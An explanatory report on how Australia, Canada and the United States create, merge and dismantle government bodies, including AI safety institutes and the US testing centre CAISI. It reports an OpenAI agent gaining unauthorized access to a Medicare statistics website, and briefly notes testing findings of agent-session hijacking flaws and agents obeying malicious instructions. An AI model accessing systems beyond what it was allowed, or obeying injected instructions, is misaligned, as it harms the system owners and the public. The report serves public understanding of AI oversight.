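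Some of the mergers have been more stable than others. Foreign affairs and trade still share a department, although the opposition once planned to separate them. In a statement in the government's archive, PM Transcripts, Hawke attributed that plan to coalition politics, because the Liberals had traditionally run foreign affairs and the Nationals trade. He had an obvious interest in saying so. But when those parties returned to power in 1996, they kept the merged department and each took a minister in it, which let them share the posts without splitting it. Governments have separated and rejoined education and employment several times, most recently splitting them in 2022.

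### Canada reorganizes first and legislates later

Canada's cabinet can reorganize departments under an ordinary statute, the *Public Service Rearrangement and Transfer of Duties Act* (1985). The act lets the cabinet, acting formally as the Governor in Council, transfer any power or duty from one minister to another and move parts of the public service between departments. The receiving minister acquires the previous minister's legal powers. The cabinet can also combine departments under one minister and one deputy minister, the official who runs a department. Unlike the British act of 1975, the Canadian act contains no procedure for Parliament to annul an order made under it.

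The act does not mention creating a department, and Canadian departments normally have their own acts. Governments therefore tend to assemble a new department by order, often under a new public name, and ask Parliament for an act later.

Kim Campbell rearranged Canada's departments by order on 25 June 1993, the day she became prime minister. One order combined the employment and immigration department with the labour department and added parts of a third (Government of Canada, 1993). Another moved the government's telecommunications agency and its Translation Bureau to the department responsible for supplies (Government of Canada, 1993).

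After Campbell lost the October election, her successor, Jean Chrétien, kept most of her structure even though he led a rival party. On 4 November, his first day in office, the *Order Transferring to the Department of Communications the Control and Supervision* (1993) merged the communications department with the one for multiculturalism and citizenship. The merged department operated as Canadian Heritage, although Parliament did not pass an act creating a department of that name until 1995. The act for Campbell's employment department, by then called Human Resources Development, followed in 1996, almost three years after her order.

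Parliament's approval may matter less than this sequence suggests. In December 2003 Paul Martin's government separated foreign affairs from international trade without waiting for legislation. By the time it sought approval, it had a minority in the House of Commons, and in February 2005 the House voted down both bills to put the split into law. The defeat embarrassed Martin, but the two departments went on working separately for another year. A new government then reunited them through an order that the Government of Canada lists among those made under the transfer act.

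The cabinet has also used the act for technology. In August 2011, the Government of Canada's *Order Transfering to Shared Services Canada the Control and Supervision* moved part of the public works department into a new agency for government computer systems. Parliament passed an act for the agency the next year. A Canadian government could assemble a separate AI office the same way, provided the office needed only staff and powers that the government already had.

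### Two institutes inside industry departments

Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 inside the federal industry department. The institute has C$50 million over five years and supports research partly through CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. In May 2025 a new prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. Solomon has no department of his own. He was still in the post in September 2026, when The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had met foreign counterparts to discuss AI safety.

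Australia announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, and internal papers show that setting it up took little formality. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), officials asked the industry minister only to "note" their approach. The institute is a branch within one of the department's divisions, funded with A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. The government could have given it more independence without going to Parliament, because the Governor-General can set up an executive agency with its own head.

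Although the institute did not need legislation, officials did not expect it to start work until April 2026, five months after the announcement, because they had to follow the usual rules for hiring staff and buying computer systems. They planned four teams to track emerging risks, test models, advise agencies, and work with regulators. The same papers describe the institute as "not a compliance or enforcement body" and confirm that it has no statutory powers.

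The Australian institute's budget is small. At a Senate hearing in early 2026, the independent senator David Pocock compared it with the British institute's A$120 million a year, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. Australia's averages about A$7.5 million a year, roughly a sixteenth as much, and it received only A$3.5 million for its first financial year. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, replied that Australia's institute would grow and that the British and Canadian institutes also belonged to government departments, which addresses its legal form rather than Pocock's complaint about money.

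Australia's AI Safety Institute can still contribute to work that other countries lead. It lists memorandums of understanding with leading AI companies and joint tests with other governments. The tests cover how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, leak data or help with fraud. One of the institute's publications, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, advises testers to record their settings and check individual results for errors. The guidance is useful but narrow, and it does not cover tests of agents.

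### The Medicare breach and Australia's planned regulator

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The company apologized, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told its chief executive that it had taken too long to report the breach, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). It was unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law. The institute had been due to start work two months before the breach, but it could not have required OpenAI to report the incident.

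Albanese had already decided to legislate on AI before OpenAI came forward, though to address other problems. In July he announced mandatory standards that would mainly cover data centres and the use of creative works. An Office of AI within his own department would prepare them, and *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, states that the office was established "effective today". Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* describes the announcement as a significant change of policy.

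The government added safety to its plan because of the breach. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Albanese promised a regulator that could penalize the companies developing the most advanced models. These companies would have to let independent evaluators examine their models and report serious incidents quickly. They would also have to maintain security throughout development, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and keep their practices up to date.

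None of this was law yet. The government planned to legislate in early 2027, and *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) notes that there was no bill and no figure for the penalties at the time of the announcement. The government was also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent harm. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulator, whereas the government needed only an announcement to set up the Office of AI.

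The Senate makes this harder than it would be in Britain. Albanese's Labor Party has a large majority in the lower house but no majority in the Senate, which, unlike the House of Lords, can reject any bill outright. Labor therefore needs votes from the opposition or smaller parties such as the Greens. The breach may make it awkward for those parties to oppose a regulator, but they can still bargain over its powers.

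An Administrative Arrangements Order cannot get around this. It could put a different minister in charge of privacy or consumer law, but those laws apply to technology in general and do not make a company submit a model for testing. Even an amendment to an existing law can be slow to take effect. Parliament passed new privacy rules in late 2024 that require organizations to disclose some kinds of automated decision-making, but gave them until 10 December 2026 to comply.

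### The failed Canadian bill and the narrower one that followed

Canada tried to legislate earlier, in June 2022, when Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have regulated what it called high-impact AI systems and provided for an AI and Data Commissioner to help the responsible minister enforce the rules. As first drafted, it would have given the commissioner little independence from the minister, because the commissioner would have been a senior official in the minister's own department.

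The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and the Governor General prorogued Parliament on his advice. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and any government bill that has not passed. The bill had been before Parliament for two and a half years, and Trudeau's government lacked a majority to pass it. The Canadian institute, which had opened two months earlier, kept operating because it did not depend on the bill.

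The government tried again on 10 June 2026 with Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media, AI chatbots and some other online services (Parliament of Canada, *Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). The commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Osler, *Bill C-34 at a glance*). In September, with the bill not yet law, Solomon promised "billions of dollars in fines" (BetaKit, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, 2026). A 3% penalty reaches $1 billion only if a company's revenue exceeds about $33 billion, so the largest technology companies and few others could face fines of that size.

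If the bill passes, the commission will still take time to set up. According to the law firm Torys (2026), the cabinet must designate a minister, appoint the members and their chair, and establish a head office before the commission can exist. The commission must then publish its draft regulations for public comment and, for some of them, consult the privacy commissioner or the federal police. These steps give companies and the public a say, but they could also leave chatbot operators waiting a long time after the vote for detailed rules.

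The bill also covers less than Australia's plan. It is mainly about protecting users, especially children, and does not provide for testing the most capable models before release. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, an advocacy group, called it a good first step but warned that much would depend on the details, according to insauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). Canada would still depend on companies' cooperation with its institute to test advanced models.

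### What the states and provinces control

Australian states and Canadian provinces have no say in how the federal government arranges its departments, but they matter when the federal government regulates, because each constitution limits what the federal parliament can make laws about.

Australia's Parliament can make laws about foreign corporations and about Australian companies that trade, which should cover the main AI developers. It has less control over where they build, since the states are responsible for planning and for much of the water and electricity supply. Albanese therefore took his standards for data centres to National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the leaders of the states and territories. National Cabinet endorsed nationally consistent standards on 26 August 2026, within two months of his announcement, so consultation was quick in this case. Agreement may be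 harder once the states compete for particular projects.

Canada's provinces are in a stronger position because they control "property and civil rights", which courts interpret to include most business regulation. In 2011 the Supreme Court advised that Parliament could not enact a proposed law creating a national securities regulator, because much of the law dealt with day-to-day matters that belonged to the provinces. A federal AI regulator could face the same objection if it supervised ordinary business uses such as hiring or lending. Rules against dangerous capabilities would probably be safer from challenge, since criminal law is a federal responsibility.

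Solomon has accepted a limited federal role in regulating data centres. The federal framework of September 2026 asks but does not require companies to build responsibly, and he said provincial regulators could make rules with "more legislative teeth". Provinces can also act on AI while a federal bill is stalled. Since 2023, for example, Quebec has required businesses to tell people when a decision about them was fully automated. But a province would find it hard to test the most advanced models, because it would need scarce experts and the cooperation of companies mostly based abroad.

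## The United States: reorganizing by statute, by presidential plan and by executive order alone

An American president needs an act of Congress to create or abolish a department, whereas a British prime minister can usually do so by announcing it. Between 1932 and 1984 Congress often let presidents use a quicker procedure, but it has not renewed that authority since. Without it, presidents have relied on what they can do alone, mainly setting up offices in the White House and cutting or moving staff in existing agencies. Donald Trump has used these powers far more aggressively in his second term than his predecessors did, and the courts have blocked only some of his actions.

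### Why Congress decides the structure

The Constitution mentions executive departments but does not list them. It provides that Congress establishes offices by law and that money can leave the Treasury only under an appropriation Congress has passed. Congress therefore creates agencies, assigns their functions and funds them. It began with the first executive departments in 1789, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

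American law also has no equivalent of Britain's single office of Secretary of State. When an act gives a power to the Secretary of Education, only that official holds it, and the president normally needs another act to transfer it to the Secretary of Labor. Congress often goes further and writes particular offices and programs into law, or forbids an agency to move money between them.

Presidents keep some discretion. The Congressional Research Service notes that agency heads can rearrange their own agencies as far as the law permits, and that a president can reassign functions that Congress gave to the president personally. Presidents can also shrink the workforce. In 1993 Bill Clinton ordered agencies to cut 4% of their full-time posts over three years through early retirement and unfilled vacancies, though he later obtained an act of Congress for his plans.

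### Fifty years of reorganization plans

As commerce secretary in the 1920s, Herbert Hoover argued that presidents should be able to propose reorganizations that Congress could then reject. Congress passed the first law allowing this in 1932, a few months before he lost the presidency. Congress repeatedly rewrote the terms, and the largest changes were to how it could block a plan.

| Version | What Congress had to do |
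|---|---|
| 1932 | Either house could reject a plan within 60 days |
| 1933 | Pass an ordinary law to stop a plan |
| 1939 and 1945 | Both houses had to reject a plan |
| 1949 to 1980 | Either house could reject a plan |
| 1984 | Both houses had to approve a plan, and the president had to sign the resolution |

The 1933 version of the president's reorganization authority gave him the most freedom, because he could veto any law that Congress passed to stop him. Congress enacted it during the Great Depression, just before Franklin Roosevelt took office. In later versions, Congress generally made reorganization plans easier to defeat.

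Congress also changed what a plan could contain. The 1949 act let a president create a department by plan, as Dwight Eisenhower did with the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1953. Congress withdrew this power in 1964, two years after the House rejected John F. Kennedy's plan for a department of urban affairs. From 1977, a plan could not abolish an independent regulatory agency, an enforcement function or a statutory program.

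Jimmy Carter's administration tried to get around the ban on new departments by proposing to rename the Department of the Interior the Department of Natural Resources and move the Forest Service and other bodies into it. Officials admitted that the idea could not pass as an ordinary bill. It failed, and in 1984 Congress banned renaming as well.

Presidents submitted 126 plans, of which 93 took effect and Congress rejected 33, or about a quarter, according to a Senate report that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cites in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees* (2025). Congress's review was therefore a real check, even though the procedure favoured the president. Most plans were minor. Harry Truman sent 41 in his second term alone, and 36 of them carried out recommendations from Hoover's commission on government organization.

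The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha*, a case about whether the House could overturn the attorney general's decision to let a student who had overstayed his visa remain in the country. But many agencies had been structured by reorganization plans that took effect under a similar veto, and members of Congress worried that someone might challenge those plans. In 1984 Congress passed an act ratifying all the plans then in force.

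No president had a chance to use the 1984 version. Ronald Reagan signed it on 8 November, and it allowed him to submit plans only until 31 December and only while Congress was in session. The Senate had already adjourned and did not return until 3 January. Nobody has therefore tested whether a president could get plans through Congress when both houses must approve them.

Reagan asked for a renewal in 1985, George W. Bush in 2002 and Barack Obama in 2012, when he wanted to merge six trade and business agencies into one. In 2004 the House passed a permanent version for intelligence agencies, but negotiators removed it from the final bill. In 2018 a Senate committee approved a similar bill, but the full Senate never took it up. Party conflict does not explain all of these failures, because Republicans held the presidency and both houses in 2004 and 2018. Obama blamed committees that "fought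 to protect their turf" and lobbyists who benefited from the existing arrangement. A committee can lose jurisdiction when an agency it supervises moves, whichever party the president belongs to.

### The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Homeland Security

Richard Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) through a presidential reorganization plan. The agency took over water pollution from the Interior Department, air pollution from the health department, pesticides from the Agriculture Department and some radiation standards from the Atomic Energy Commission. Neither house of Congress rejected the plan, and the agency opened less than five months after Nixon proposed it.

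After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush first tried to manage without a new department. On 8 October he set up an Office of Homeland Security in the White House by executive order. Its director, Tom Ridge, could coordinate agencies but had no legal control over their budgets or staff. Members of Congress called for a department, and in June 2002 Bush proposed one himself. The resulting act merged all or part of 22 agencies into the new department.

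| | Environmental Protection Agency | Department of Homeland Security |
|---|---|---|
| Legal route | Reorganization plan | Act of Congress |
| President's proposal | 9 July 1970 | 6 June 2002 |
| Legal effect | 2 December 1970 | Signed 25 November 2002 |
| Main transfer of staff | 2 December 1970 | 1 March 2003 |
| Approximate staff | Under 6,000 | 170,000 |

The plan took effect after 146 days and the act became law after 172, less than a month longer. This comparison makes ordinary legislation look faster than it usually is, because Congress was responding to the deaths of nearly 3,000 people and leaders of both parties wanted a department. Even so, the bill stalled in the Senate over how far the president could relax civil service rules for the department's staff. It passed only after Republicans won control of the Senate in the November elections.

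Susan Collins, the senior Republican on the Senate committee that considered Obama's request in 2012, cited the creation of the Department of Homeland Security as proof that Congress could reorganize government without special procedures. An administration witness replied that Congress had acted because of a crisis. For AI, the witness had the better argument, since a government would want an oversight body in place before a disaster, though Collins's point still holds for a country that has already had a disaster.

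The plan also achieved less by itself than the EPA's reputation suggests, because it collected powers that pollution laws had already given to other officials. The agency got much stronger powers over air pollution four weeks after it opened, when Nixon signed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970. The reorganization statute, which is still in the US Code but inoperative, bars a plan from giving an agency any function not already authorized by law. Hardly any federal law deals with the testing or release of AI models, so a similar plan for AI would have few powers to collect.

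Integrating Homeland Security took much longer than passing the act. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, put the department's transformation on its list of high-risk programs in January 2003, before most of the staff had moved. A decade later the office narrowed its concern to the department's management, and the department received its first clean audit opinion on all its financial statements for the 2013 budget year. Congress did not merge its own committees to match. In 2004 the commission that investigated the 2001 attacks counted at least 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over the department.

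Some agencies never fitted well into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). After the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responded poorly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress gave it more autonomy within the department. In June 2026 Representative Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, described a proposal to turn the department's main components into separate bodies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation*). That would require another act of Congress. Merging agencies by statute is therefore risky, because the next president cannot simply undo the merger if it works badly.

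### The Reorganizing Government Act of 2025

Representative James Comer introduced the *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* (H.R. 1295) in the House on 13 February 2025, and Senator Mike Lee introduced the Senate version (S. 583) the same day. Both bills would revive the 1984 procedure until 31 December 2026 and remove several of its limits. A plan could then abolish, merge or rename whole departments. It could also abolish independent regulators, enforcement functions and programs that Congress had established by statute.

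Congress would still have to approve each plan within 90 days, and the president would have to sign the resolution. But a plan would be easier to get through the Senate than an ordinary bill, which opponents can usually block by filibuster unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Reorganization plans would be exempt from the filibuster, so a simple majority could pass them.

The sponsors mainly argue that the government has grown too large and that Congress is too slow to reduce it. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Comer and Senator Lee Introduce Bill* (2025) says each of Trump's plans would get an up-or-down vote. A one-page summary, the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Reorganizing Government Act*, adds that some wasteful programs are beyond the reach of executive action because Congress created them by statute. The House Oversight Democrats' *FACTS on Republicans' "Dismantling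 Government Act"* uses this point against the bill, which it calls an admission that Trump lacked the authority to delete agencies himself.

The Democrats also object that members could not amend a plan, and so might have to accept cuts to a popular program in order to pass the rest. That is a real drawback, although the 1984 procedure lets the president revise a plan during its first 60 days, so members could bargain for changes. The Democrats are wrong to call the power "unilateral", since both houses would have to approve every plan. More than 200 organizations opposed the bill, according to the campaign group Accountable.US.

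The bill would help a president close a regulator much more than create one. It bans any plan that creates a net increase in federal staff or spending. It also keeps the rule against new functions, so a president could not use it to give a new AI agency the power to inspect models. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as permitting new departments, but the House text keeps a clause against creating a body outside the existing departments and agencies, so it is uncertain whether a president could create one.

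The House committee approved the bill by 23 votes to 20 on 25 March 2025 and formally reported it on 27 January 2026. The wtfvote.us tracking page, *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*, lists the bill's placement on the House calendar that day as the last action. Even if Congress passed the bill in December 2026, Trump, like Reagan in 1984, would have only a few weeks to submit a plan.

### What a president can do by order alone

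Presidents can most easily create offices close to themselves. The Executive Office of the President, which houses most of the president's policy staff, dates from a 1939 reorganization plan, and presidents have added units to it by executive order ever since. Such an office has as much influence as the president gives it, but it gains no authority over private companies.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump turned the US Digital Service into the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was not a department despite its name. Obama had set up the service in 2014 to improve government websites and computer systems. Renaming it the US DOGE Service immediately gave Trump a team with staff and money. DOGE's temporary arm was due to finish by 4 July 2026, The Daily Signal reported.

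DOGE soon had influence over much larger bodies. On 11 February Trump ordered nearly all agencies to prepare large layoffs and reorganizations. Under a memorandum issued two weeks later, they had to send their plans to DOGE and to the president's budget and personnel offices, and to aim for the "maximum elimination of functions that are not statutorily mandated". By mid-May about 40 rounds of layoffs were under way at 17 agencies.

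The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, disappeared fastest. Kennedy set it up by executive order in 1961, and Congress gave it a statutory basis in 1998. Trump froze foreign aid on the first day of his second term, and within two weeks Secretary of State Marco Rubio became the agency's acting head. By March the administration had cancelled more than 80% of its programs. A federal judge in Maryland found that dismantling the agency probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later. On 1 July 2025 the State Department took over the remaining work, although Congress had not passed an act abolishing the agency.

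The administration has taken longer over the Department of Education. In March 2025 it announced layoffs that, with earlier departures, would halve the department's staff of about 4,100. It then began to transfer the department's work to other departments through agreements with them. The Labor Department, for example, runs education programs for which the education secretary formally remains responsible.

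Legislation followed the change, as it often does in Canada, but Canada's cabinet has a statute that lets it transfer duties first. House Republicans introduced bills in the summer of 2026 to write the agreements into law (Newhouse, 2026, *Former civil servants and union request IG investigation*). One would move the department's school and higher education functions to the Labor Department (Carter, 2026, *Mark Harris introduces bill moving key education programs to Labor Department*). A union and former civil servants asked an inspector general to investigate one of the transfers. Lawmakers from both parties also resisted the reorganization and pressed for its cost to be disclosed (Heckman, 2026, *Education reorganization faces bipartisan pushback, as lawmakers push to disclose price tag*). A department spokesperson called it "downright malpractice" to reject the changes before they could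 show results.

### What the courts decided about restructuring

The Supreme Court has not made a final ruling on how far a president acting alone can restructure agencies. Its two best-known decisions, both from July 2025, were interim orders that let the administration continue while the cases went on.

In *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*, unions, nonprofit groups and local governments challenged the order of 11 February. In May, Judge Susan Illston in California stopped the agencies from carrying it out. She wrote that a president needs Congress as a partner for any large reorganization of the executive branch, as quoted in WBHM's *A federal judge further halts Trump's radical transformation of government*. On 8 July the Supreme Court suspended her injunction. It thought the government was likely to show that the order and the memorandum were lawful, but it expressed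 no view on any agency's plan. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result because the order told agencies to act "consistent with applicable law".

As Jackson's dissent explains, nobody in the case argued that a president could restructure the government alone. The administration said it was making staffing decisions, which the law allows, and the challengers said cuts on this scale amounted to a reorganization. Which description was right depended on the facts, and Illston had far more evidence from the challengers, who submitted 68 sworn statements to the government's one. She found that some plans would remove more than half of an agency's staff. Jackson thought the Supreme Court should have left that finding alone until a trial.

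The order left opponents to challenge the plans one by one, which required seeing them first. On 18 July, Illston told the government to hand the plans over confidentially. The appeals court paused her instruction five days later, SCOTUSblog reports, but eventually declined to block disclosure, according to E&E News' *Appeals court orders government to reveal reorganization plans*. Meanwhile, the agencies could go on with the layoffs.

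In *McMahon v. New York*, a judge in Massachusetts had ordered the Department of Education to take back the employees it was laying off. On 14 July 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the order, with three justices dissenting. This allowed the layoffs to go ahead, but the Court gave no reasons, so the decision does not establish that they were legal.

Challengers have done better when they could point to a specific law:

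- In September 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the federal personnel office had illegally directed agencies to fire their probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires. This was a ruling on the merits, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *American Federation of Government Employees v. United States Office of Personnel Management* (2025). The government has appealed.
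- In November 2025 Congress put a pause on layoffs into the law that ended a government shutdown. Illston enforced it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Enjoining Reductions in Force*.
- In September 2026 a judge held that a plan to cut FEMA's staff by half was unlawful, according to ABC News' *Federal judge rules Trump DHS plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026). An act that Congress passed after Hurricane Katrina forbids the homeland security secretary to reduce the agency's capabilities substantially.
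- On 13 October 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily stopped the Department of Agriculture from closing offices and relocating staff, as Raw Story's *Judge slams brakes on Trump's 'unlawful' plan to uproot thousands* (2026) reports. He thought the plan probably broke limits that Congress had placed on moving money, according to Law360's *Unions, Nonprofits Get USDA Reorganization Plan Blocked*.

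Congress can therefore protect an agency better by writing detailed limits into its statute or budget than by relying on its general power over how government is structured. For an AI office, Congress could set a minimum number of technical staff or forbid the government from spending the office's money on anything else.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the end of protected commissioners

A president who cannot abolish a regulator may still be able to control it by replacing its leaders. Congress long tried to prevent this at agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute let the president fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about the FTC.

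In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Lower courts ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Unlike the two orders of July 2025, this was a final decision on the constitutional question.

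Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to voters for its use and must therefore be able to dismiss those who exercise it. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them, all of which the majority regarded as executive work. Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be an exception.

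On the same day, the court allowed Lisa Cook to remain a Federal Reserve governor after Trump had tried to fire her. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes this as a 5–4 decision that applies until the lower courts resolve her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) goes further, describing it as a ruling that upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors because of the bank's distinct history. Either way, a new AI regulator could hardly claim a similar history.

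The ruling probably applies to most other independent regulators. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expands Trump's power over the federal bureaucracy* counts roughly two dozen of them. It is less certain whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials and ordinary civil servants. *A President Unbound*, an article on the California Law Review's website, argues that the court effectively overruled other precedents too, while the Congressional Research Service treats the question as open. The answer matters for AI oversight because mostly technical staff will judge whether a model is dangerous.

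Congress can still create an AI regulator, and the president would still need an act of Congress to abolish it. But if the regulator ordered a company to delay a model, it would be enforcing the law against a private party, which is the majority's test for executive power. The president could then fire the regulator's leaders for giving the order, and a fixed term would no longer protect them.

Congress could instead require the Senate to confirm the agency's leaders, require votes from members of both parties before the agency acts, or set a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present. These rules restrain an agency that the president controls, but they do little to make it act when he doesn't want it to. A quorum can even help him, because he can fire enough members to leave the agency unable to decide anything. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum this way in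 2025.

### Whether shrinking is now easier than creating

A president legally needs Congress to create or abolish a statutory agency, but in practice dismantling one has become much easier than creating one. Trump closed most of USAID within months and halved the Department of Education's staff without an act of Congress. He could not have created a regulator with power over AI companies in the same way, because no executive order can give an agency that power.

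One reason is that statutes usually state what an agency must do and seldom how many people it must employ. An administration can therefore remove staff until the agency barely functions and still argue that its legal duties are intact. Another reason is that an unlawful layoff does its damage while the court deliberates, whereas an unlawful new regulation has little effect if a court suspends it. When Alsup ruled against the firing of about 25,000 probationary workers, he did not order their reinstatement. Some had found other jobs, and the agencies had changed so much that "many probationers would have no post to return to", as Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* quotes him.

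The comparison is less one-sided for offices that only advise or test. Bush set up a White House security office in four weeks and Trump created DOGE in a day, so a president who wanted more AI expertise could get it quickly. A later president can also rebuild a depleted agency without new legislation if its statute and budget survive. Rebuilding would be slow where the work depends on scarce specialists, whom AI companies could hire in the meantime at salaries the government would struggle to match.

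## The United States' AI testing centre: an office without its own statute

The US Commerce Department runs a small office that tests the most capable AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has since renamed it twice, removed a director after four days and stopped it from publishing its assessments. Neither administration needed a vote in Congress for any of this, because the office has no statute of its own.

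### Founding and first renaming

The institute grew out of an executive order that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Among many other tasks, the order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing AI models. Two days later the administration announced that an AI Safety Institute inside NIST would do this work. NIST already had a legal basis for it because a 2020 act had added a section on AI to the agency's duties, according to the US Code published by Counsel Stack.

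NIST publishes measurements and voluntary standards but does not regulate companies, so the institute had no power to demand access to their models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily signed agreements that gave it access to their new models before and after release.

The one compulsory rule in Biden's order required companies training the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about the training and the results of their safety tests. Biden imposed it without Congress by relying on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents obtain information from industry for national defence. Donald Trump ended the requirement on 20 January 2025 by revoking the order. A president can thus gain some power over AI companies quickly by finding a new use for an old statute, but the next president can give up that power just as quickly.

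The institute survived the revocation because the Commerce Department had created it. But its position was still weak. A second order required officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked one, and the institute's director left in February.

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main contact in government for testing and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign AI systems. Britain had made a similar change to its own institute, AISI, four months earlier. But Lutnick also expected CAISI to help resist foreign regulation that he considered a burden on American companies, a role with no counterpart at AISI.

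The centre continued its technical work under its new name. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the agent's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That month the centre also published an assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

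### Removals and silence in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. The White House had him removed four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Chris Fall replaced him. In May the department deleted, without explanation, the part of its website describing the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

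By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. Fall's tenure also ended after a few months, when he resigned, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. The Associated Press reported these events in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published by ABC News on 8 November 2026.

Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing models. The halt therefore mainly affected people outside the government, who could no longer see the test results and could not tell whether the administration was following the centre's advice. If a statute had required the centre to publish its results, the administration would have had to persuade Congress to change the law or risk a lawsuit.

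### The decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. It also delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A government would want expert testers for decisions like these, but Transformer found that the centre was only peripherally involved.

The Commerce Department formally decided to block Anthropic's models. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do, and his office seems to have tested one of them days before that model went offline. But the result depended more on a contest among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser, David Sacks; his chief of staff, Susie Wiles; the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent; and several business leaders. Even Lutnick, the commerce secretary, apparently had less influence than some of the others.

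Transformer cites a list, first reported by Politico, of seven officials who gave input when the White House first responded to Mythos. The list includes the national cyber director and the Commerce Department's head of export controls, but nobody from the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on reopening access to its models.

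The Anthropic case is a partial exception to the rule that a government needs a new statute to constrain AI developers. Congress had already given the Commerce Department power over exports of sensitive technology, and the administration applied that power to AI models. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign users. They don't require companies to submit models for testing, and they don't define in advance what counts as safe.

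The Commerce Department's power and expertise were also in separate offices. As Transformer points out, nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. The White House could reasonably want to weigh trade and security as well as test results, but the centre had no guarantee that its results would be considered.

Transformer also compares the centre with AISI, using the documents that the developers published about these models. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that the centre found. This is some evidence that AISI did more useful testing, as one would expect from its size, but the centre may have reported its findings privately.

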